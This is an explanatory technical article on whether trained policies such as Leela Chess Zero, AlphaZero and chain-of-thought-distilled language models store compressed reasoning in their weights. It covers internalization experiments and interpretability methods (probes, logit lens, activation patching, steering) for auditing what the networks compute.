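# Whether learned AI policies store compressed reasoning, and how their stored judgments can be audited

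## What it means for a policy to store reasoning

In machine learning, a policy is the function that a trained system uses to turn a situation into an action or an answer. In a neural network, that function depends on the weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with no search and no written steps. Many systems do more than this before they act. A chess engine usually searches through possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best. A language model can write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Search and written reasoning take time, so developers often train a network to directly give the output that the slower process would have reached. Researchers call this internalization.

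Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, joins a neural network to a tree search that spends most of its effort on the moves that look promising so far. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, took games that the engine had played against itself with a search of 600 nodes (positions examined) per move. They trained a new network of 191 million weights to predict how the search had spread its effort over the legal moves, and then let this network play with no search at all. On one forward pass per move it reached a rating of 2374 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, and it solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. (They anchored the scale to the rating that an earlier paper had reported for a rival network, so the figure does not translate directly into a human tournament rating.)

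The weights retain something from the search, but we can't identify it from the rating alone. The network could store remembered positions, rules of thumb, a general sense of what matters on a chessboard, or a small search that runs inside the forward pass. Each of these would fail in different situations, so the difference matters to anyone who relies on such a system. It matters more for language models, because there is often no engine to check their answers against.

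### Four things that training can leave behind

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached using a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces. It then worked backwards to the best move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The program could also save positions it had met in play, each with the score the search had produced. The saved scores, the feature weights and the search procedure were separate pieces of code or data that anyone could read. A neural network has only its weights, and whatever answers, scoring rules or search procedures it has learned are mixed together in them.

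*Answers to particular cases* are the simplest thing to store. A policy that stored only these would do well on the cases it was trained on and fall back on some default for the rest. Its network would probably have activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that identify familiar cases, and would share little computation between cases.

A *heuristic* is a rule that is usually right on the training cases but does not carry out the full computation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, an attack by a knight on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to play purely from how it looks on the board. Such a rule works on new boards that resemble the training boards, but fails when the pattern is present and the move is bad, for example because the knight can be captured.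 Evidence of a heuristic inside the network would be features of the current position that push the output towards a move, with no sign of the moves that come after.

A *stored judgment* is a disposition, fixed in the weights, to weigh a kind of consideration in a certain way across many situations. A simple example is the three-to-two ratio that Samuel set between the value of a king and that of an ordinary piece. Because of this ratio, his program would trade three ordinary pieces for two kings, or the reverse, whenever doing so gained some positional advantage. No one wrote a rule for that trade. It follows from the ratio, as do the program's choices in many positions Samuel never considered. He also noted that reversing the sign of the piece term would make the program play to lose its pieces, and that learning would then make it better at losing them.

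A policy that stores judgments should favour the same consideration whenever the same two conflict, even in new cases. Its errors should also lean in one direction, such as too much caution everywhere, while a policy made of unrelated heuristics would err in all directions. Inside the policy, an auditor would look for a quantity that tracks the consideration and shifts choices in many unrelated positions when an experimenter raises or lowers it. The distinction between stored judgments and heuristics is not sharp, because a large set of rules that all happen to favour safe moves will behave much like a single weight on safety, and an auditor may have trouble telling the two apart.

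The last possibility is a *procedure* that the network carries out within the forward pass, such as look-ahead, where it works out later moves or consequences to choose the present move. If the network does this, it should play correctly in unfamiliar cases, including those where the obvious pattern misleads, up to some limit set by the number of layers. The prediction about the network's internals is the most demanding of the four, because the intermediate results (the reply, the move after the reply) should be present in the activations, and tampering with them should change the choice. Jenner and colleagues report evidence of this kind for Leela's network in certain tactical positions, but stress that they do not claim it for every position. One policy can contain all four and use different ones in different situations.

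Testing a policy on new cases can help show whether it stores reasoning or memorized answers. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of about 270 million weights to copy the best moves of Stockfish, a leading search engine. Before training, they removed every board with more pieces of a kind than a normal starting set contains (three white queens, for example) and every board where one side had two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on such boards. Between 97% and 98% of its moves were legal, although nothing in the test setup forced legal moves, and memorized answers cannot explain that. The quality of the moves held up less well. The network matched Stockfish's first choice on 56% of ordinary test boards and about 30% of the unusual ones. On an extreme set, with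 up to fifteen white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

The network may have learned the rules as a procedure and good play as a set of heuristics, but the data don't settle this. On puzzles with unusual pieces, where one move is clearly best, agreement with Stockfish dropped only slightly (from 70.5% to 67.7%), so part of the fall elsewhere may reflect the number of reasonable moves available. A network that looked ahead but misjudged the strange positions at the end of each line would also show the same decline. Tests on new cases rule out a lookup table, but learning more requires examining the network's internals or choosing new cases that test the reasons for a move.

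### Conclusions without their reasons

The training target in the chess example shows why the reasons can go missing. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe it for an earlier Leela network. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the search visited move $a$ from position $s$. The target is the share of visits each move received,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)},$$

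and training lowers the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $p_\theta$ is the network's own distribution over moves. A tree of several hundred positions shrinks to one number for each legal move. The lines of play that made a sacrifice sound, or a natural capture a blunder, are not in the target at all. Training may still produce a network that works some of them out for itself, if this is the best way to predict the numbers, but nothing guarantees it.

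Samuel ran into a small version of the problem in checkers, where two kings against one is nearly always a win. If a program has stored all such positions with winning scores, every move from one of them leads to a win, and the program has no basis for choosing the direct route over aimless shuffling. The score records that the position is won, but not how to win it. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move it was passed back through the tree, so that nearer wins scored higher. He blamed several early failures at machine learning on the neglect of this point.

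Psychologists test for the same gap in animals. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then, away from the lever, learned to associate the reward with nausea. Adams then returned them to the lever but withheld the reward, so that they could not learn from the bad outcome during the test. Animals that press because they expect and want the reward should now press less, while animals in which the situation directly triggers the press should keep pressing. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have repeatedly found that the behaviour of animals and humans is sensitive to this change in the reward after moderate training but insensitive after extensive training.

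Computational neuroscientists describe an overtrained habit as a cached value, a number attached to an action that is quick to look up but cut off from the outcomes that once justified it. Cognitive scientists similarly describe amortized inference, in which a mind does a long calculation once and reuses the result on later questions that resemble the first. This reduces computation, but it can lead to errors when a new question only looks like the old one. None of this is evidence about neural networks, and the effect of long training in rats, in particular, may not carry over to them. The experimental logic does carry over. An experimenter can change what made the conclusion right, keep the situation looking the same, and see whether the choice changes too.

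### The formal definition

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the idea a precise form. Write $h_\theta$ for the function that a network computes with weights $\theta$, and $P(h_\theta)$ for the function that results when some slower procedure $P$ uses this network, perhaps many times, to produce an output. The procedure may query the network but may not alter its weights. New weights $\theta'$ internalize the procedure if two conditions hold for every input $x$ in the input space $\mathcal{X}$:

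$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Time}_{h_{\theta'}}(x) < \mathrm{Time}_{P(h_\theta)}(x).$$

The new weights must give the same output as the slow procedure $P$ on every input, in less time. For a chain of thought, $P$ runs the network $T$ times, appends each new token (a word or piece of a word) to the text, and returns the last one. A network that internalizes this gives the same last token after a single pass. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, $P$ is the tree search. Tsilivis and colleagues describe Samuel's checkers program in the same way. With a look-ahead of two moves, the slow procedure is $P(h_\theta)(x) = \max_a \min_b h_\theta(x_{ab})$, where $x_{ab}$ is the position after the machine's move $a$ and the opponent's reply $b$. Learning adjusts the weights of the scoring function $h_\theta$ until it gives this backed-up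 score directly.

This definition requires the network to agree with the slow procedure on every input. A network that agrees only on inputs like those in its training data has not internalized the procedure in this sense, however good its test scores. Tsilivis and colleagues found that their own experimental networks fell short in this way. They therefore add a looser notion, which requires only that the average losses of the fast and slow systems, over a given distribution of inputs, differ by no more than some small $\varepsilon$. Most training in practice aims at something like this. The looser notion is much weaker than it may appear, because two systems can have equal average loss and make their mistakes on entirely different inputs.

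The Chessformer result supports at most the looser claim, because a rating and a puzzle score are averages over sampled positions. Strictly, the result also falls outside the definition, which requires the slow and fast systems to belong to the same class of networks. The teacher had about 100 million weights and the student had 191 million, so this is a case of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

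The definition also doesn't specify what the weights contain. It constrains only outputs and running time, so a lookup table that covered every input and ran fast enough would satisfy it, just as an internal search would.

### Looking inside the network

Four techniques supply most of the internal evidence. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the best move two turns ahead, counting each player's move as a turn. It was right 92% of the time on positions where Leela finds a single best line. A high score may partly reflect what the probe itself learned to compute, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes on untrained networks.

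The *logit lens* passes a middle layer's activations through the network's own output layer, so it needs no new classifier. The result shows what the network would answer if the remaining layers added nothing. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the method to Leela's policy network and had the policies from different layers play each other. The policies' ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after the eleventh of fifteen layers and 2268 for the full network, which is some evidence that the readings are meaningful. A poor reading is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may hold information in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

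*Activation patching* tests which activations in a network affect its output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, one intact and one slightly altered, copies selected activations from the altered run into the intact one, and measures how much the output changes. What the test can find depends on the alteration. Jenner and colleagues looked for changes to a single square or piece that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network, because they expected shallow heuristics to mostly miss such changes.

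In *steering*, the experimenter adds a direction to the activations, such as one that separates safe positions from risky ones, and checks whether behaviour changes across many inputs. Steering is therefore the natural test for a stored judgment. But adding a large multiple of the direction can move the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, and the result is then little evidence of how the network ordinarily decides.

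Probes and lenses show that a network contains information, but not that it uses the information. A chess network's input includes the whole board, so a probe may well be able to recover whether the number of pieces is odd, even though this has no bearing on the choice of move and later layers may not use it. Patching and steering test for causal influence by intervening on the network, but information that influences the output does not necessarily decide it. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but the full network plays another. In those cases, the information about the winning line was still active and still raised the probability of the right move, but something else in the weights had a greater effect.

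## How training turns slow reasoning into fast behaviour

Leela Chess Zero follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a good first example because its slow process is a search, and anyone can write down exactly both the search and the number it passes to the network. In language models the slow process is usually a chain of thought, which provides more material for training.

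### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a position $s$ and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and the value $v$ is a number that estimates the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training repeats four steps.

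1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play. At each point along a line it picks a move that has few visits so far, a high probability under the policy, and a high average value over the positions it has led to.
2. The share of visits that each move received becomes the target $\pi$, as in Leela's training. The program draws the move it actually plays from these shares.
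3. Play continues in this way until the game ends with a result $z$.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The second, the cross-entropy, pulls the policy towards the search's shares, and the third keeps the weights small. The next games use the new weights, so a better policy directs the search to better moves, and the search then produces better targets. The program also adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search, because otherwise the search might never try a move that the policy had rated too low. Training the chess version took 44 million games and 700,000 weight updates.

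Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search visits them 600, 150 and 50 times. The targets are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. Suppose also that the policy currently gives these moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so it prefers the second move. The cross-entropy is then

$$-(0.75\ln 0.2 + 0.1875\ln 0.5 + 0.0625\ln 0.3) \approx 1.41.$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.70, when the policy equals the target. The network turns a raw score for each move into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the policy's probability minus the target's, here −0.55, 0.3125 and 0.2375. An update therefore raises the score of the first move and lowers the other two. After enough updates on positions like this one, a single forward pass favours the move that the search took 800 simulations to find.

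Two different searches can end with the same visit counts, such as 600, 150 and 50. In one, most of the 600 visits follow a forced line that ends in checkmate. In the other, they spread over dozens of quiet continuations that each look slightly better than the alternatives. Both searches produce the same targets, so the policy gets the same update and the difference between them is lost. The value output doesn't recover that difference, because its target is one number for the whole position and comes from the result of the game.

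Training on visit counts also discards the search's estimates of how good each move is, as Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*. When there are many bad moves and the search is short, it may spend most of its visits on bad moves. Training on the counts then makes those moves more likely, even though the search rated them poorly. Hamrick and colleagues tested this on Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each, where a chosen share of the actions ends the attempt. With short searches and many fatal actions, an agent modelled on AlphaZero had trouble retaining which actions were safe. An agent trained on the search's value estimates did much better, and with longer searches both agents reliably solved the task. AlphaZero's 800 simulations probably protect it from the worst of this problem. But even the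 agent trained on value estimates stored just one number per action, without the reasons for it.

The loop also can't guarantee that the network will match the search on every position, which Tsilivis and colleagues' strict definition requires. As they note about the earlier AlphaGo Zero, the loss trains the network to match the search only on positions that occur in the program's own games.

### Removing the written steps

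Unlike the intermediate results of a tree search, those in a chain of thought are already in a form the network can learn to predict. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used this to move the reasoning steps into the weights. They trained a model to write out its working before the answer, then deleted the working a little at a time, starting from the front, as they continued training.

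Their example is 12 × 34. The model reads and writes digits in reverse order, because this makes the products easier to predict. The working is 84 + 063 (that is, 48 + 360) and the answer is 804 (that is, 408). At stage 0 the model learns to produce all of it. At stage 1 the first 8 is gone from the training text, so the model has to go straight to 4 + 063 and then the answer. By stage 6 all six tokens of working are gone, and the model must produce 804 directly from the question. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the working and $y$ the answer, the loss after removing $s$ tokens is

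$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1},\dots,z_m \mid x).$$

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Writing out the full working for such a problem takes about 246 tokens, and the model answered about 11 times faster than a version that did so. The same model trained only on questions and answers scored 0% on nine-digit products and 29% on four-digit ones.

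This comparison is informative because both models have the same architecture and do the same amount of computation at test time. A network of this size can evidently compute the product without writing anything down, but ordinary training can't find the right weights from questions and answers alone. The written steps guide training to those weights, after which the network no longer needs the steps.

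Removing reasoning tokens changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) after every removal and occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to smooth the transition. Accuracy on seven-digit multiplication got worse when they left out either measure, removed tokens twice as fast, or removed them from the end instead of the beginning. The model never learned to do eleven-digit multiplication without some written working, but with part of the working removed it still scored above 70% at four times the speed.

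Internalization worked less well on word problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model Mistral scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalizing them, and 38% when trained without them. For another model, Phi-3, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so internalization recovered almost none of the benefit. The steps may be harder to absorb because each word problem needs its own chain of them, while multiplication follows the same procedure every time. These experiments don't test that explanation.

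An earlier method tried to copy the reasoning more directly. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an "emulator", a network trained to predict, from the question alone, a teacher model's internal states as it writes out its steps. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 97% on four-digit products but only 10% on five-digit ones, where stepwise removal reached 95%. Leaving the network's internal computation unspecified worked better than training it to reproduce the teacher's internal states.

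### Distilling prompts and longer deliberation

Training can also build the effect of a prompt into a model. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the same language model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt, such as a page of instructions, and the student learns to respond as the teacher does without the prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the model first receives instructions and a task, and writes its working on a scratch-pad before its final answer. Training then teaches the same model to give that answer from the task alone, so the training target omits the working, much as AlphaZero's visit counts omit the lines of play.

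The questions used in training determine what the student retains. With only one question, the student can succeed by learning just what the prompt implies for that question. *Doc-to-LoRA* therefore recommends training on many questions per prompt for robustness. It also names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for internalization, since they must otherwise stay in the model's input throughout deployment. Suppose such a prompt tells the model to weigh the risk to third parties heavily. After distillation, the model might hold a stored judgment about third parties or only a collection of cautious answers, and its outputs on the training questions would be the same either way. Developers who train models on stated reasons to change the models' values face the same ambiguity.

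Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used more elaborate procedures as the teacher. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) uses "System 2" for any technique in which a model produces intermediate text before its final response, including debates between several models. According to that paper, distilling these techniques lowers running costs and improves performance. However, Tsilivis and colleagues list the work by Yu and colleagues among those with mixed results on more sophisticated reasoning problems. They also cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that internalized reasoning can overfit to specific patterns and fail to generalize.

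*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a long reasoning trace a model can absorb. It used two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model of about 4 billion weights that can run with or without an extended "thinking" phase. The teacher received the problem and the first part of a trace that had led to a correct answer, while the student received only the problem. The student wrote a response, and training pulled its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how much of the trace the teacher received, from none ($\alpha = 0$) to all of it ($\alpha = 1$). At $\alpha = 1$, the student had to produce its solution with no trace at all.

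| Task | Untrained student | Teacher | Student at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86%, about 260 tokens | 94%, about 2,300 tokens | about 92%, roughly 8 times fewer tokens than the teacher |
| Graph colouring | 29%, about 1,500 tokens | 92%, about 6,000 tokens | 12%, about 70 tokens |

On GSM8K, the trained student's solutions are an eighth as long as the teacher's, but that is still close to 300 tokens, slightly more than the student wrote before training. The solutions have room for worked steps, so the student may not have fully internalized the reasoning. In graph colouring, the task is to assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The fully trained student wrote little more than the answer on this task and did worse than before training. With $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the student kept some of its written reasoning and beat the teacher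 by 4 to 5 points, using a half to two-thirds of the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the model still needs some intermediate text for this task.

Shorter output is also a poor measure of how much reasoning has moved into the weights. In mathematics, the student trained at $\alpha = 0$, where the teacher had no part of the trace to pass on, wrote responses about as short as those of the student trained at $\alpha = 0.7$. Kalwar and colleagues think this kind of training tends to settle on one of the teacher's several response styles, and that here it happened to settle on a brief one.

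### Counting without writing the count

Word problems and graph colouring make it hard to tell why internalization fails. Tsilivis and colleagues chose a task simple enough to control completely. A counter modulo $n$ starts at 0, adds each input in turn, and keeps only the remainder after division by $n$:

$$q_{t+1} = (q_t + \sigma_{t+1}) \bmod n.$$

For $n = 3$ and inputs 2, 1, 2, 2, the states are 2, 0, 2, 1, and the answer is the final state, 1. The experiments compared three kinds of training on counters of 15, 20 and 25 steps, and on a task in which the inputs reorder three objects and the order of operations matters. Direct training gave the network only the inputs and the final state. Chain-of-thought training also included every intermediate state. Internalization started with these intermediate states and removed them one at a time from the left, as Deng and colleagues had done.

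For each configuration in the main comparison, they trained 30 networks from different random starting points. They counted a run as a success if the network gave the right final state on more than 95% of test sequences. They reported success rates instead of average accuracy because runs tended to either work well or end near chance. Memorization can't explain the successes on the longer tasks, because a counter modulo 3 has about 850 billion possible sequences of 25 inputs and each run trained on 6.4 million.

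Direct training failed, while chain-of-thought training succeeded. Internalization often succeeded too, but less reliably in one comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7. There, about a third of runs succeeded when the researchers removed the states from the left, and none did when they removed them from the right. They suggest that removal from the right keeps changing the position at which the network has to do the hard part of the calculation, while removal from the left keeps that position fixed.

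In training, every input was equally likely. The researchers then ran an out-of-distribution test in which larger inputs were more common. The rule and the sequence length stayed the same, so a network that had learned to add modulo $n$ should do equally well on both sets of inputs. Chain-of-thought networks showed little or no drop, but internalized networks succeeded far less often than they had on inputs drawn as in training. In two runs that the researchers tracked through training, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test declined progressively as more of the written states disappeared.

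A calculation illustrates the hypothesis that Tsilivis and colleagues offer about the cause. With written states, a counter modulo 3 only has to add one of three inputs to one of three states. All nine cases occur constantly in training, and changing the frequency of the inputs creates no new ones. Without written states, the network has to combine 25 inputs at once. Their sum averages 25 in training and 40 in the out-of-distribution test, and only about one in several thousand training sequences has a sum as high as 40. If the network has learned to turn common sums into remainders, it may have learned little about the rest. The written procedure generalizes because its steps are small, and internalization removes those small steps.

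This problem is milder than it would be for a network that had stored only answers, since the internalized networks handle new sequences of the familiar kind. Its severity also depends on what counts as unfamiliar. Kalwar and colleagues report that their students generalized well to harder problems of the same type, and better than students that learned by copying shortened traces. They attribute the difference to training each student on its own responses. But many of their students still wrote out part of their reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about reasoning that has moved entirely into the weights.

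### Whether the steps move into the layers

A natural picture of internalization is that each layer of the network computes one step of the written chain of thought, starting with the first step in the first layer and ending with the answer at the top. If that were right, an auditor might be able to recover the original reasoning by reading the layers in order.

The results on counters are mostly evidence against this picture. A 25-step chain copied in this way would need about 25 layers, but the networks in the main comparison had four, and some one-layer networks also succeeded on simpler counters. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of the same total size with 4, 10 or 25 layers on a counter modulo 7 over 25 steps. Making the layers wider helped more than adding layers, and the 25-layer networks were poorly suited to the task. Wider layers let a network do more computation in parallel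 rather than in more sequential steps, so this suggests that the internalized computation runs largely in parallel. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such parallel solutions exist and that the number of layers they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Internalization succeeded less often when $n$ was prime, and counters modulo 11 and 13 were harder than those modulo 14, 15 and 16. In the written version every step is a small addition whatever $n$ is, and chain-of-thought training worked about equally well for all of them, so the difference must come from what the network does instead of the written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a network can count modulo $n$ by working separately with each prime-power factor of $n$. To count modulo 15, for example, it can keep one count modulo 3 and another modulo 5, which together determine the answer. The width this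 needs grows with the sum of the factors, so 15 needs about $3 + 5 = 8$ units, while 13 needs 13. They conjecture that a more compact solution is easier to learn. This doesn't fit 16 well, which was easier than 13 even though it is itself a prime power and the construction saves nothing. The proof shows only that compact solutions exist, not that trained networks use them.

Reasoning steps can line up with layers when the network and the training are designed for it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies parity, the question of whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. The written steps form a tree that combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so eight bits give seven steps on three levels. Training removed one level at a time, and in the paper's analysis each level moved into its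 own layer. But the design restricts each position to information from lower levels of the tree and leaves blank positions in the input where the network can hold intermediate results. Even then, the number of layers matches the number of levels, not the number of written steps. An auditor can't assume this arrangement in a network that wasn't designed for it.

### What the parity proof guarantees

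Tsilivis and colleagues also give a proof for parity, using a simpler network whose weights can be read directly. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at $k$ hidden positions, which the network has to learn. The written steps are the running parities of those bits, and the last step is the answer. For example, if $x = (1, 0, 1, 1)$ and the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, the steps are 1, 0, 1, because the number of ones so far is odd, then even, then odd.

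Learning this from questions and answers alone is computationally hard. Knowing two of the three hidden positions predicts the answer no better than chance, because the third bit flips it half the time. A partly correct guess therefore does not reduce the loss, and gradient descent gets no signal to follow. The written steps remove this obstacle. The first step equals the first hidden bit, so the network can find that position without knowing the others, and each later step adds only one more hidden bit to the step before.

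The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer (the network type behind most language models) with a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions. The network takes a weighted sum of the bits and passes it through a fixed function that gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Training has $k$ phases, each of which uses a fresh batch of examples and ends by rounding the weights to whole numbers. If the batches are large enough (on the order of $d^3$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor), then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the network writes every running parity correctly after the first phase and gives the final parity directly after the last, in both cases for every possible input. The total running time is polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability.

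In the example, the weights behind the network's first output develop as follows:

| Phase | Weights on the four bits | Weighted sum for $x = (1,0,1,1)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, −1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, −1, −1) | −3 | 1 |

Each phase adds one hidden position to the sum, and the network's successive outputs during training repeat the written steps. The finished network adds three bits and checks whether the total is odd, without computing the 1 and the 0 that came first. Its answer still matches the slow procedure's on every input, as the strict definition requires. A probe for those intermediate steps would therefore fail, but an auditor could not infer from that failure whether the answer is reliable.

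The internalized networks that broke down on unusual inputs in the counter experiments had to learn more than the network this guarantee covers. In the theorem, the function that separates odd from even is built in and is correct for every whole number. Training only has to find which bits to add, and once it has, it doesn't matter how unusual an input is. The counter networks also had to learn the corresponding function, from examples in which some sums were very rare. Tsilivis and colleagues believe this is the main reason the guarantee doesn't match the experiments, though they leave a proof that covers the failures to future work.

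They also kept the slow procedure available by mixing examples with many written states and examples with few, instead of removing the written states in stages. A token in each input specified how long the answer should be, so one network could answer directly or write out its count on request. It did better on unusual inputs when it wrote out the full count, whereas the network trained by gradual removal did not recover in this way. An auditor can compare the mixed network's quick answers with its worked ones, and a disagreement points to inputs where the shortcut may have failed.

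## What chess and Sokoban networks compute before they move

Games are a good place to check whether a network looks ahead, because an engine can supply the correct line of play, so researchers know which future moves to search for in the activations. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, with 50 milliseconds of computation for each. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict the estimates. The network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program plays the move with the highest score. Unlike the visit shares that Leela learns from, these targets record how good each move is, but neither kind of target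 records why a move is good.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while Stockfish, at the speed used to produce the training data, reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

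Some of its failures come directly from the training data. The network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It can also switch from one winning plan to another without finishing either, much as Samuel's checkers program could move back and forth without progress in a won ending. This happens because Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, which erased the difference between mate in three and mate in five. To limit this, they let Stockfish choose among the top moves when the game was already overwhelmingly won, so the ratings include a little outside help.

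Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. But strong play alone doesn't show whether the network looks ahead or relies on good heuristics. Solving a whole sequence doesn't show this either, because the network sees a new position after each reply and only has to find the next move.

The effect of depth is similarly ambiguous. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. With two layers, a network solved 55% of a set of puzzles, and with four it solved 41%. Networks with eight, sixteen and thirty-two layers solved about 80%. A step-by-step calculation would need several layers, but so would heuristics that build on features from earlier layers.

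### Three tests on Leela's policy network

The version of Leela's policy network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares involved in those moves. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations at h4 should affect that choice.

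The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. They discarded a puzzle if a tiny network of 390,000 weights gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves, because simple heuristics might then be enough to solve it. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave at least 50% to each of the winning side's moves and the tiny network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. They chose these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results.

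They measured effects in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives to the correct first move.

The first test was activation patching, one square and one layer at a time. Each altered board differed from the original by a single pawn or piece, which was enough to cut Leela's probability for the correct move below 10%. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

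The second test removed a single link between two squares. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between positions, and each of Leela's heads has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 30% of the puzzles, the largest weight in head 12 of layer 12 carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

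Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Those heads might otherwise register what the rook could do from there. In puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that the network computes the consequences of a move before making it.

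The third test was the probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead. It copies the structure of the attention head and scores each square $y$ as a possible landing square for the third move by

$$h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1},$$

where $h_y$ stands for the activations at $y$, $t_1$ is the landing square of the first move, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A stored pattern such as "sacrifice on g6, then mate on h4" could also support such a probe, so the two interventions are stronger evidence than the probe.

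The choice of puzzles affects all three results. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where zeroing the single attention weight did less than zeroing the rest of the head. The filter also removed every puzzle that Leela gets wrong, including any that its middle layers solve. The squares of the opponent's reply were not as important, which is surprising if the network follows the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much attention.

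### Longer lines and alternative moves

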